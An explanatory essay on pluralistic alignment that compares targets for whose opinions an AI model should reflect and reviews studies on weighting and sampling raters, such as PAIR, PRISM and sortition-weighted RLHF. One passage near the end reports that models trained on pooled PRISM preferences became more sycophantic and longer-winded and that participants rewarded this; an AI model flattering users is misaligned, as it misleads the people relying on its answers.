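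Some models already come close to this target on certain questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models vote in Swiss referendums, where there are only two options and the majority's answer is therefore also the median one. GPT-5.4 agreed with the popular vote 97.9% of the time, and most models were closest to the parties Die Mitte and the FDP, rather than to the Social Democrats or Greens. Grok agreed only 60.4% of the time, largely because it voted yes in just three of 48 referendums. The models may have known some of the results from their training data, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are good at finding the median. Still, it contrasts with the lean towards Democrats on American survey questions and suggests a model can be near the median on one set of questions and far from it on another.

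### An equal voice for each group

Under population matching, the old town's strong preference for R has little influence because few people live there. Equal group voice gives each area a third of the weight, and R rises to 50%. Political systems sometimes do the same. Every US state has two senators, whether its population is under a million or nearly 40 million. The usual justification is that communities have interests as communities, which a larger neighbour could otherwise always outvote.

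The drawback is that people no longer count equally. One old-town resident has as much influence on the result as six suburban ones. The suburbs end up with a utility of 0.28, the lowest of the three, so equal voice does not protect whoever is served worst.

A more basic difficulty is that the result depends on how the groups are drawn. If the suburbs are split into north, east and west, each with the same opinions as before, there are five groups instead of three. Equal voice then gives L 40%, M 26% and R 34%, so L overtakes R even though nobody has changed their mind. If every resident is a separate group, equal group voice becomes population matching.

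Real surveys make this worse because they can divide people by age, religion, income and many other attributes, and everyone belongs to several of these groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the formula for combining groups into a population does not work when groups overlap. They also note that dividing people more finely leaves fewer respondents in each group. In a survey of 1,000 residents, about 100 would come from the old town, and the 80% figure for R would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Population matching gives that figure a tenth of the weight, while equal voice gives it a third.

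A developer can make manipulation harder by fixing the groups before seeing any answers, or by adopting an established list, such as the characteristics that discrimination law protects. This makes the choice of groups easier to defend, but it still isn't neutral, because a group missing from the list isn't represented as a group.

### The worst-served group

The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel applies this thought experiment to AI and suggests that people behind the veil might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from the technology and those who lose out. A strong version of this principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. If the principle applied worldwide, an AI system would have to help the world's worst-off people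 to count as aligned. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel also argues that AI increasingly shapes the basic institutions of society, so standards of justice for those institutions apply to it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add a reason based on what raters know. If most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, for example, a model trained on the majority's judgements will almost certainly cause harm. The people most exposed to a harm tend to know more about it, so a developer might recruit them as raters, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Algorithms exist for training a model on the worst-off target, but someone still has to define what counts as being badly served.

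Harsanyi used a device similar to the veil to argue for equal weights. A person who is equally likely to be any resident, and who cares only about the average, would have the model always answer L, which is worth 0.40 on average, compared with 0.36 for the even lottery. A more cautious person would judge each option by its worst outcome and choose the lottery. The two disagree about how much risk a person behind the veil should accept, and survey data cannot resolve that disagreement.

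This target also requires comparable utilities. Suppose hearing their own answer matters twice as much to people in the inner districts and the old town as to people in the suburbs. The best mix for the worst-served group then moves to L 73% and R 27%. The people who care more get their answer less often, because each R now gives them twice as much utility and the suburbs need more L's to match it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a single scale for such comparisons exists, but they accept that some comparisons are clear. If someone avoids a little inconvenience by not wearing a mask and makes another person severely ill, the illness should count for more. The worst-off target is easier to defend for serious harms like this than for opinions about streets.

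As with equal voice, someone must define the groups. Splitting the suburbs into three identical parts makes no difference under this target, because the lowest utility stays the same. But if every resident is a separate group, the worst-served person does best when the model gives each of the three answers a third of the time. An answer that only one person prefers would then appear as often as one that half the city prefers.

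A more practical problem is that the group furthest from a model's opinions may not be the worst off in any sense Rawls had in mind. The old town could be the richest part of the city. In OpinionQA, the poorly matched groups included widowed people and Mormons, but the score doesn't measure whether the mismatch harms any of them. A developer would need evidence of such harm before using an opinion gap as a measure of disadvantage.

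### When people have the facts wrong

Any target that counts opinions can lead a model to give wrong answers to factual questions. Suppose the survey had asked whether last year's new car-free streets cut local shops' takings (L), made no difference (M) or raised them (R), and residents had given the same answers as before. If takings had actually risen, the model would be right 32% of the time under population matching, never under the median target, and half the time under the other two.

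Collecting more opinions helps only if people are more often right than wrong. The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet showed this for questions with two possible answers. If each of 101 people is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%.

Using opinion-based targets only for questions with no correct answer deals with the shop takings, but not with the residents who want fewer car-free streets because they wrongly believe that the streets ruined local shops. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss aiming for what people would prefer if they were better informed. They regard this as a partial remedy, since people's preferences also change for reasons other than learning, and the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. Somebody also has to work out what better-informed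 residents would say, because the survey doesn't provide that answer.

Moral mistakes raise the same problem, but there is no agreed way to check for them. Gabriel observes that past societies accepted serious injustices, that people today may be making similar errors, and that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality. This concern applies to all four targets, since each ties AI to present opinion.

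### Alternatives to counting opinions

Some critics object to relying on survey answers, which may be reactions of a few seconds. Supporters of deliberation want people to hear evidence and argue before anyone counts their views. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) links this tradition most closely with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who saw deliberation as a way for the better argument to prevail over bargaining power. It also reports the standard criticism that real deliberation inherits inequalities of status and information and so favours some speakers. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes a tension between deliberation and preference training. Deliberation depends on equal voice, mutual respect and reasoned justification, but people's revealed preferences may favour validation and avoiding conflict.

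Deliberation is also expensive, and simulating it looks unpromising for now. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer eight questions as 640 invented citizens. Before any discussion began, each model's citizens were 23 to 31 percentage points away from the real population, and GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. Even real deliberation would only partly solve the problem of choosing a target. An assembly of residents might change the city's 40/28/32 split, but unless its members agreed unanimously, the developer would still have to decide how to handle the remaining disagreement.

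Gabriel's alternative starts from procedure and seeks principles that people with different values could regard as fair. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else with evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel considers principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights, principles chosen behind a veil of ignorance, and principles endorsed by a democratic process. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar view, that alignment is a governance problem and needs legitimate input from the people AI affects.

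Each route has weaknesses, several of which Gabriel acknowledges. The most widely supported human rights mostly rule things out, and they don't help decide how many car-free streets a city should have. Published codes of AI ethics converge on words such as "fairness", but the people who use these words disagree about what they require. Voting brings back the problem of choosing a rule. If the city's residents voted on the four targets, and each area backed the one with the highest utility for it, the suburbs would carry the vote for population matching. If each area had one vote, equal group voice would win, backed by the inner districts and tied for first place in the old town. Each way of voting selects the target that resembles it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list as unsolved the question of who chooses such rules and how to make the choice open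 to challenge.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters in RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report their own preferences, so their judgements are evidence about the standards for a good assistant. On this view, developers should train a model to meet those standards, which people would negotiate for each role that AI plays. They suggest that a good assistant recognises that some choices are hard, does not pretend to know which option is best, and helps the user make an informed decision. Asked about car-free streets, it would not give L, M or R as its own opinion, and its distribution of survey answers would be irrelevant.

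This fits what users want from an assistant better than any of the four targets does, but people may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms should be much easier than agreeing on how to compare everybody's preferences, which is plausible for broad norms. They also reply that a model could follow the norms people would agree to if they did negotiate, but this gives a lot of power to whoever estimates the hypothetical agreement. They also distinguish the goal from the rule for combining ratings, which is a tool and need not have the same form as the goal. This distinction is useful even to somebody who keeps one of the four targets. A developer who cares about the average person might still give extra weight to a minority's ratings of harm, because those ratings are better informed.

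The simplest alternative is for the model to stay neutral or decline to answer. Neutral answers did well with the Americans whom Westwood, Grimmer and Hall surveyed, so this is more than an evasion. But Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response encodes an opinion, including a refusal. A model that refuses to discuss car-free streets, for instance, treats the subject as more contentious than the many others it discusses freely. The models tested on OpinionQA rarely refused when given the option, with rates as low as 1–2%.

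A neutral answer that covers all three positions avoids refusal, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that such answers encourage deliberation. But the model must still decide how much space each position gets. Giving L, M and R equal space ignores how much support each has, while giving them space in proportion to their support is population matching within a single answer. This choice is less important than when the model states one opinion, because the user sees all three positions. An AI agent can't stay neutral, though, if a resident tells it to pick a charity or rank planning proposals.

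### One model or many

So far, a single model has served the whole city. If residents could choose among three models, one that always answers L, one M and one R, each could find a model that matches their opinion. Even if each area had to choose one of the three for all its residents, the suburbs and inner districts would each have a utility of 0.6, and the old town 0.8. A single model for the whole city can give the worst-served group a utility of at most 0.35.

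In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a market would serve people this well even if the companies in it had aims of their own, such as a drug manufacturer whose diagnostic system favours its own products. In their mathematical model, companies first commit to how their systems will converse, and each user then picks the most useful one. The key condition is that each user's utility is approximately a weighted sum of the companies' utilities, with no negative weights. If companies can also tailor their systems to each user, then in every equilibrium every user is nearly as well off as with a perfectly aligned system that has the information all the companies share. If some user did worse than this, at least one company would gain by making that user a better offer.

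The condition fails if the companies' models are too alike. If every model on the market ranks L above R, as the one at the start of this section does, then any positive combination of them does too, so no combination can represent the old town. Adding one company whose model ranks R above L could fix this, even if that model suited nobody perfectly.

A user's utility can also depend on whether the company can tailor its system to each user. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which a company gives its only user full information, and that user's utility is 1. A second user then arrives, from whom the company would rather withhold the information. If it must offer both users the same system, it withholds the information from both, and the first user's utility drops to two-thirds.

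The researchers tested their conditions on OpinionQA, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. A group's utility from an answer was the share of the group that gives it. Weighted combinations of models approximated the groups' preferences better than the best single model or a simple average did, and adding models improved the fit. Some groups remained harder to serve; among ideological groups, very conservative people were the hardest. When every user must get the same system, coverage depends heavily on which companies are present. The error in the guarantee for the worst-covered group is multiplied by about seven with the best single model and by more than 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two models greatly reduces that factor, although for religious groups the reduction took four or five models.

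These results show that the models' opinions varied enough to take the theory seriously, but not that competition works. The models were not competing, and the researchers measured average errors, whereas the theorems require worst-case ones. More recent evidence on variety is discouraging. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that 19 leading models gave the same answers to a questionnaire about Swiss politics 92.3% of the time on average, making them more alike than politicians from a single party.

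A market would also be best at giving people what they already think. Collina and colleagues' measure of utility counts that as success, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that models which adapt to each group could deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little loss in separate models when one person's model barely affects anyone else, but they consider disagreement dangerous when the effects on others are large. A resident's chat with a model about car-free streets has little effect on other people. But when a city council uses a model to summarise thousands of comments on its street plan, everyone has to live with what the council decides, so residents cannot each pick their own summary.

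## Choosing and weighting raters to match a population

If a whole city shares one model and the developer wants that model to match the city's population, recruiting raters becomes a sampling problem. Survey researchers face the same problem, because the people who answer polls are never a perfect cross-section of the public. They usually correct for this with post-stratification, which means sorting respondents into groups and weighting each person so that every group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

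### What weights correct and what they cost

A rater in a given group receives

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

Suppose half of the city's adults are under 45, but 80 of a developer's 100 raters are. Each younger rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each older rater gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 70% of the younger raters and 30% of the older ones prefer an answer that favours car-free streets, the raw vote is 62% in favour. The weighted vote is 50%, as it would be in a balanced sample. To give every group equal influence regardless of its size, the developer would replace the population shares in the formula with equal shares.

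The correction makes the result depend heavily on 20 people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give an equally precise average. The standard approximation is

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In this case the effective sample is 100²/156.25 = 64, so the developer pays 100 raters but gets the precision of 64. Discarding younger raters until the groups were equal would leave 20 of each, a sample of 40. With only five older raters among the 100, each would have a weight of 10 and the effective sample would be 19.

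In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied post-stratification to the people who label training data. Their method, PAIR, rescales the resulting weights, rounds them to whole numbers and copies the judgements of under-represented raters accordingly. Any training program can then use the data without modification.

They tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets, each with 12 real judgements of whether it was offensive. In their invented population, half the people were less likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive and half were more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. A balanced dataset had six judgements per tweet from each half, and a skewed one had six from the lenient half and three from the strict half. PAIR weights the lenient judgements at 0.75 and the strict ones at 1.5, rescales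 these weights to 1 and 2, and so copies each strict judgement once. This restores the total to 12 judgements per tweet, but the formula above gives an effective sample size of only eight.

Eckman and colleagues then trained a text classifier on each dataset and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of real raters who had called each tweet offensive. Skewed data made the predictions worse, and the error grew as the difference in opinion between the two halves of the population increased. With PAIR, the predictions were about as good as with balanced data. A score based only on the classifier's yes-or-no predictions barely differed between the datasets. For hate speech, which raters reported in only about a sixth of their judgements, PAIR did not help overall, although it showed signs of helping on the tweets on which people were most evenly split.

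In preference training, a small β turns a probability into something close to a verdict. If a starting model argues for and against car-free streets equally often and β is 0.1, ideal training on the raw 62% vote produces a model that argues in favour 99% of the time, while training on the weighted vote leaves it at 50%. If 80% of younger and 50% of older raters had instead preferred the answer in favour, weighting would lower the vote from 74% to 65%, but the trained model would still argue in favour 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.997% without weighting. With a small β, weighting matters a great deal when it changes which answer is ahead, but otherwise it leaves nearly all of the opinion gap in place.

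### A citizens' assembly of raters

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to make real raters representative. They used PRISM, a dataset that links preferences to detailed information about the people who expressed them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited its 1,500 participants through Prolific, which finds paid participants for research. They asked each person to have six conversations: two on any topic, two on a topic that reflected their values, and two on a topic that was controversial in their community or country.

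In PRISM, up to four of 21 models answered a participant's opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest. The conversations cover many of the contested subjects on which surveys find opinion gaps, such as abortion and religion. PRISM includes a sample of about 300 people from each of the United States and Britain, recruited to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The full dataset, however, leans towards white, Western and educated people, and all participants speak English.

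Sana and colleagues wanted raters who resembled American adults, so they set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the US population, so a group with 20% of the population had to make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. The largest panel they could form from PRISM under these rules had 145 members.

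Many different panels of 145 meet the quotas. Organisers of citizens' assemblies face the same choice and often make it by lottery, a practice called sortition. Sana and colleagues used a sortition algorithm called LEXIMIN, which maximises the chance of selection for the rater least likely to be picked, then for the next least likely, and so on. Two raters with the same seven attributes have the same chance of being picked.

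Sana and colleagues used the lottery to train models in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and ran DPO only on its members' 5,737 comparisons. For the Soft Panel, they kept all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters and weighted each rater by their probability of being drawn.

With a single attribute, the Soft Panel gives raters the same relative weights as post-stratification. In the earlier example of 100 raters, a balanced panel of 40 needs all 20 older raters and 20 of the 80 younger ones, so their selection probabilities are 1 and 0.25. The ratio is four to one, the same as between the post-stratification weights of 2.5 and 0.625. With seven attributes, the lottery's probabilities have to respect all the quotas at once.

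Sana and colleagues also prove that the two schemes have the same aim on average. Let Lᵢ be the average loss on rater i's comparisons, that is, how badly the model currently fits them, and let k be the size of the panel. For a particular panel S, Hard Panel training minimises

(1/k) × (sum of Lᵢ over the members of S)

Rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ and contributes nothing otherwise. The average of this quantity over all the panels the lottery could draw is therefore

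(1/k) × (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ)

Every panel has k members, so the raters' probabilities add up to k. The expression is therefore an average of their losses weighted by those probabilities, and Soft Panel training minimises this average.

The Soft Panel also wastes less information. No probability exceeds 1, so the squared probabilities sum to at most k, and the effective sample is at least k²/k = k. In the example it is 64, against 40 for the drawn panel. Soft Panel training should do about as well as training on a typical Hard Panel, or better.

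### How the panels performed

To test this, Sana and colleagues trained versions of Llama and compared them using a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 Americans had written by proposing and voting on rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. Five models answered every question: one for each panel, one trained on all of PRISM, one trained on PRISM's American sample, and the base model without any preference training. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers shuffled each time.

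The scores in this table are for the largest Llama model, which has eight billion parameters. Each score is the average number of rival answers, out of four, that GPT-5.2 ranked below the model's own.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average passes through the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
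| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model won 61.8% of its head-to-head comparisons against the model trained on all of PRISM, and the Soft Panel model won 52.0%. The order in the table was the same for two smaller Llama models and for six methods of combining the rankings.

These results do not fit the proof very well, though they do not contradict it, because the proof concerns what the training minimises and not how the finished models behave. Both panels aim at the same demographic balance, and the Soft Panel has at least as large an effective sample, yet it gained only a small fraction of the Hard Panel's advantage. Demographic balance alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the Hard Panel's lead.

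The number of training passes could also explain the scores. Sana and colleagues gave every model 3,538 training updates, enough for two passes through the full dataset. The Hard Panel's dataset is a tenth the size, so its model trained on each comparison about 20 times. In the table, the models with more passes have higher scores. All the models started from a base model, so repeated training on a small set of preferred answers may simply have produced a better assistant.

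Sana and colleagues knew that the smaller datasets changed the models more. They retrained the Hard Panel model and the American-sample model for fewer steps, so that the total change matched that of the others, and the order stayed the same. This is useful evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but the shortened runs still went through the data about 12 and 7 times. The comparison did not include a random panel of 145 raters trained for just as long, which would be a much better control because it would lack only the quotas.

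The Hard Panel beat the American sample and the Soft Panel scored below it, although both panels use the LEXIMIN lottery. This weakens the suggestion that the Hard Panel did better because LEXIMIN protects people with rare combinations of attributes and treats similar people alike.

The Soft Panel's 2-point advantage over the full pool could come from its demographic weights or from weighting raters equally. Both panels give each rater's comparisons the same total weight before applying any demographic correction. The model trained on all of PRISM does not, so a participant who supplied 80 comparisons counts twice as much as one who supplied 40. One more training run, with equal weight for every rater and no demographic weights, would separate the two effects.

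GPT-5.2 also slightly favored longer answers. The longer of two answers won 53.7% of the time, a larger margin than the Soft Panel had over the full pool. Sana and colleagues reasonably conclude that length cannot explain their main ranking, but a small difference in length could account for much of a 2-point advantage.

### Who was on the American panel

Of the 145 people on the panel, 56 took part in PRISM from the United States, 27 from Britain and 62 from elsewhere. Sana and colleagues allowed this because the pool had too few Americans to fill all the quotas, and they acknowledge the compromise. The panel therefore resembled Americans in age, religion and education, but most of its members were from other countries.

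A rater's country can matter a lot. Matching Russians and Americans on age and education would probably not remove their disagreement about democracy and the economy in the surveys that Durmus and colleagues used. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) compares raters in the United States and India and reports that the Americans' ratings were significantly more similar to one another than to the Indians'. In PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings. Llama 7B fell seven places when they counted only people in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven when they counted only people in Africa.

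The model trained only on Americans lost 57.6% of its comparisons with the Hard Panel model. It should have had a clear advantage if the test had measured how well a model reflects distinctively American views. Perhaps the constitution contains few such views, or the number of passes had a larger effect than everything else.

Sana and colleagues drew just one panel. Their confidence interval for the Hard Panel's win rate over the full pool, 60.2% to 63.4%, comes from resampling the test results, so it does not account for variation in who was selected. A different 145 people might have produced a noticeably better or worse model. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that random samples of 100 PRISM participants were too noisy to separate the ten most popular models clearly. The agreement between the three sizes of Llama does not remove this uncertainty if all three were trained on data from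 the same people.

The judge is another source of doubt. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, interpreted the clauses and ranked the answers. Its five rankings for each question agreed well, which shows that it was consistent, but not that the 1,000 people behind the constitution would have ranked the answers the same way. Testing that would require human judges.

Their agreement on principles could also hide disagreements about what the principles mean. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read what PRISM's participants wrote about how an AI model should behave. 49% asked for truthfulness, by far the most common request. Some of them wanted claims backed by expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular truths that they thought others were censoring. All three groups could vote for an honesty clause and then prefer different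 answers to a question about immigration.

Sana and colleagues did not measure an opinion gap before or after training. They used the constitution to test whether a model follows rules that many Americans support, whereas an opinion gap concerns questions on which Americans disagree. A model could get better at following the rules while its answers to divisive questions moved further from the public's. This is a particular concern because they set β to 0.1, the value that turned a 62% majority into 99% in the example above. Running the OpinionQA questions on the five finished models would show whether the gap had widened, and would take little compute.

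*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the study, adds more panel sizes, more weighting functions and a second preference dataset. It concludes, more cautiously, that the correction is "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive when drawing a panel means discarding a lot of better data.

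### When demographic weights can close a gap

Weighting by an attribute corrects a skew only if people who differ in that attribute also judge answers differently. Eckman and colleagues make this point about PAIR. Their simulation met this condition by design, because the only systematic disagreement was between the lenient and strict halves.

Younger people make up 80% of the 100 raters but 50% of the population, so the raw vote misses the population figure by 0.3 times the difference between the two age groups. Weighting removes this error but adds noise, because it reduces the effective sample size. When opinion is close to evenly split, weighting gives a smaller expected squared error only if the groups differ by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 1,000 raters, this threshold drops to about 4 points.

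A quota on an attribute that doesn't predict people's preferences can do harm, because each added quota reduces the number of panels that qualify. With seven quotas, Sana and colleagues could use only about a tenth of PRISM's raters. If marital status, for example, has no bearing on which answers people prefer, a quota for it shrinks the panel without making its preferences more representative.

Researchers disagree about whether demographics predict raters' judgements. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people rate online comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Compared with white raters, Black raters gave scores about 0.29 points higher and Hispanic raters about 0.30 points lower. Scores from people in their late twenties and thirties differed from those of the youngest raters, but women's scores were almost the same as men's.

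Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed these ratings and found no clear effect of any demographic attribute by itself. They think their result may differ from the original because the original analysis accounted for differences between comments but not between individual raters. Each person rated about 50 comments, so one unusually strict person supplies about 50 strict ratings, which can look like a characteristic of that person's ethnic group. Accounting for individual strictness leaves much less evidence of group differences.

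Maurer and colleagues found the same result in a second dataset, on hate speech, where no attribute had a clear effect alone but age and ideology did in combination. Older raters gave lower scores than younger ones among conservatives, but higher scores among liberals. Quotas that treat each attribute separately, like those of Sana and colleagues, can miss such a pattern because a panel can have the right number of older people and the right number of conservatives but far too few older conservatives.

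They also randomly split the 4,309 raters of a third dataset in half. The two groups had similar demographics and had judged the same texts, but only about half of the effects they found appeared in both groups. This counts against relying on a single panel, since two demographically similar groups of raters can still differ in what they would teach a model. The only rater characteristic that mattered by itself in both groups was a moral attitude, the importance raters attached to protecting vulnerable people from harm.

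The method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so the results may omit some real group differences. All the datasets also concern offensive or hateful text, and people may disagree along different lines when they choose between an assistant's answers.

The best evidence on such choices comes from Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each person talked to two unnamed models side by side about a subject they chose and picked the better one. The researchers ranked 28 models, post-stratifying the results to census data. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and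 tenth among those over 55.

This is a good reason to weight raters by age, especially given the poor match with people over 65 in OpinionQA. It gives less support for weighting by party, which made little difference to which model people liked. However, most people probably did not choose to talk about politics. Ranks can also move several places when models are nearly tied. All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

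A developer could in principle include politics among the quotas, but not with PRISM data, because PRISM's standard demographic questions cover religion, education and employment and omit party and ideology. The sortition panels could therefore only indirectly correct the gap that studies of language models report most often, between Democrats and Republicans, to the extent that age, religion and the other quotas correlate with politics.

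The demographic balance of a panel can still affect who is satisfied with the model it chooses. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues simulated panels that each chose one of the 21 models for everybody in PRISM's American sample. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole sample slightly better but its non-white members less well. The panels chose between finished models, so the simulation does not show how much they would change a model through training. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

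A follow-up with real users suggests a limit to what demographic weights could add. Two years after PRISM, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of its participants for a blind comparison of four versions of Llama. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a version trained on everyone's PRISM preferences 4.3 points above the standard model. They rated a version that had also learned from each participant's own earlier ratings 5.8 points above the standard model, so personal tailoring added only about 1.5 points to pooled training.

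A person's own ratings should reveal far more about their preferences than their age or religion does. If a model gains so little from those ratings, reweighting the pool by demographic group would probably gain less for the average user. Reweighting might do more for a group that is heavily outnumbered in the pool. A better method might also have learned more from the individual ratings, since each participant had supplied only a few dozen comparisons. Still, most of the benefit of PRISM's data seems to come from preferences that its raters share. Some of that benefit came from style, because the trained versions wrote longer answers and were more sycophantic, and participants rewarded both. Once Kirk, Liu and colleagues adjusted for length, the advantage of the version trained on everyone's preferences shrank sharply.

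## When the candidate answers are all alike

PRISM's raters may seem to agree so much partly because the models' answers were so similar. A rater can choose only among the answers on the screen, and recruiting different raters does not change those answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how narrow that choice is by asking 15,000 people which answers they preferred and comparing their choices with what 21 models write.

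### People's choices and models' answers

The study uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

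The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four answers to each. For 70% of the prompts, two of the answers reflected opposing values, either traditional and secular-rational or survival and self-expression. A third answer balanced the two, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. Zhang, Milli and colleagues scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0, then averaged each person's scores.

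In every country the averages were near the balanced position, but many people fell clearly on each side of both dimensions. The countries hardly differed, so weighting raters by country would change the mix of values little on prompts like these.

The 21 models then answered the same prompts in English, and GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. Nearly all the models' averages were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had scores at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less consistently, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

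The 41% figure is a rough estimate. It leaves out every choice of the default answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, so including it gave people two chances to pick that side. But the default's popularity also suggests that many people like what models already write. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, the exclusion also left a typical American with fewer than three choices on each. Even people choosing at random would then get widely scattered scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so some of the measured spread is probably noise.

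Developers normally sample each candidate answer independently, at a "temperature" that controls how random the choice of words is. When models wrote four answers to a prompt this way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and only 30% included one that favoured survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably make the values more varied, because different words can express the same values. When asked "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four answers with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

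### Why weights cannot restore a missing answer

Suppose 60 of 100 raters support more car-free streets and 40 oppose them. The model writes two candidate answers, both in favour, one citing cleaner air and the other more trade for local shops. 80% of the supporters choose the answer about air, while 90% of the opponents choose the one about shops. The developer gives the opponents' votes extra weight because they worry that the model neglects them.

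| Weight of each opponent | Vote for "cleaner air" | Vote for "more trade" | Vote for an answer against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 10 | 19% | 81% | 0% |

An answer's weighted vote is the sum of the weights of the raters who chose it, so the last column stays at zero whatever the weights. The weights still change the training, and could mislead the developer. A model trained on the bottom row argues for car-free streets by promising customers to shopkeepers, but the comparisons don't record that 40 raters disliked both answers, as a rating scale might have.

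Real models occasionally write the missing answer, and a reward model may learn something about it from other prompts, but the signal can be very faint. If a model's written answers were as lopsided as text-davinci-003's answers to OpinionQA, with over 99% on one option, at most 4% of independently sampled sets of four answers would contain an alternative.

### Asking for answers that differ

Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling as a remedy, so that once a set contains one kind of answer, a similar one is less likely to join it. With a single instruction, they tell one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming the values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. With independent sampling, if each answer had a 4% chance of being traditional,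 a set of four would include a traditional answer about 15% of the time, and a set would need 23 answers to reach 60%.

To test whether this helps training, the researchers took the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations and prepared three sets of candidate answers: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers Llama 3.3 wrote when told to vary them. GPT-4o then played a rater who always wanted one particular value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table shows how often the largest model, after imitation training and DPO, beat its untrained version at expressing that value, again with GPT-4o as judge. A score of 50% means training made no difference.

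| Value the rater wanted | Ordinary sampling, one model | Ordinary sampling, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Taking answers from 21 models barely helped, because the models favour similar values. Varied answers helped even with self-expression, which models already favour, since a rater who wants more of a value needs to be able to reject answers that express less of it. But the smaller Llama, when given ten preferred answers in its prompt instead of being trained, expressed survival values less often than before with varied examples (43%), and did slightly better with PRISM's original answers (49%).

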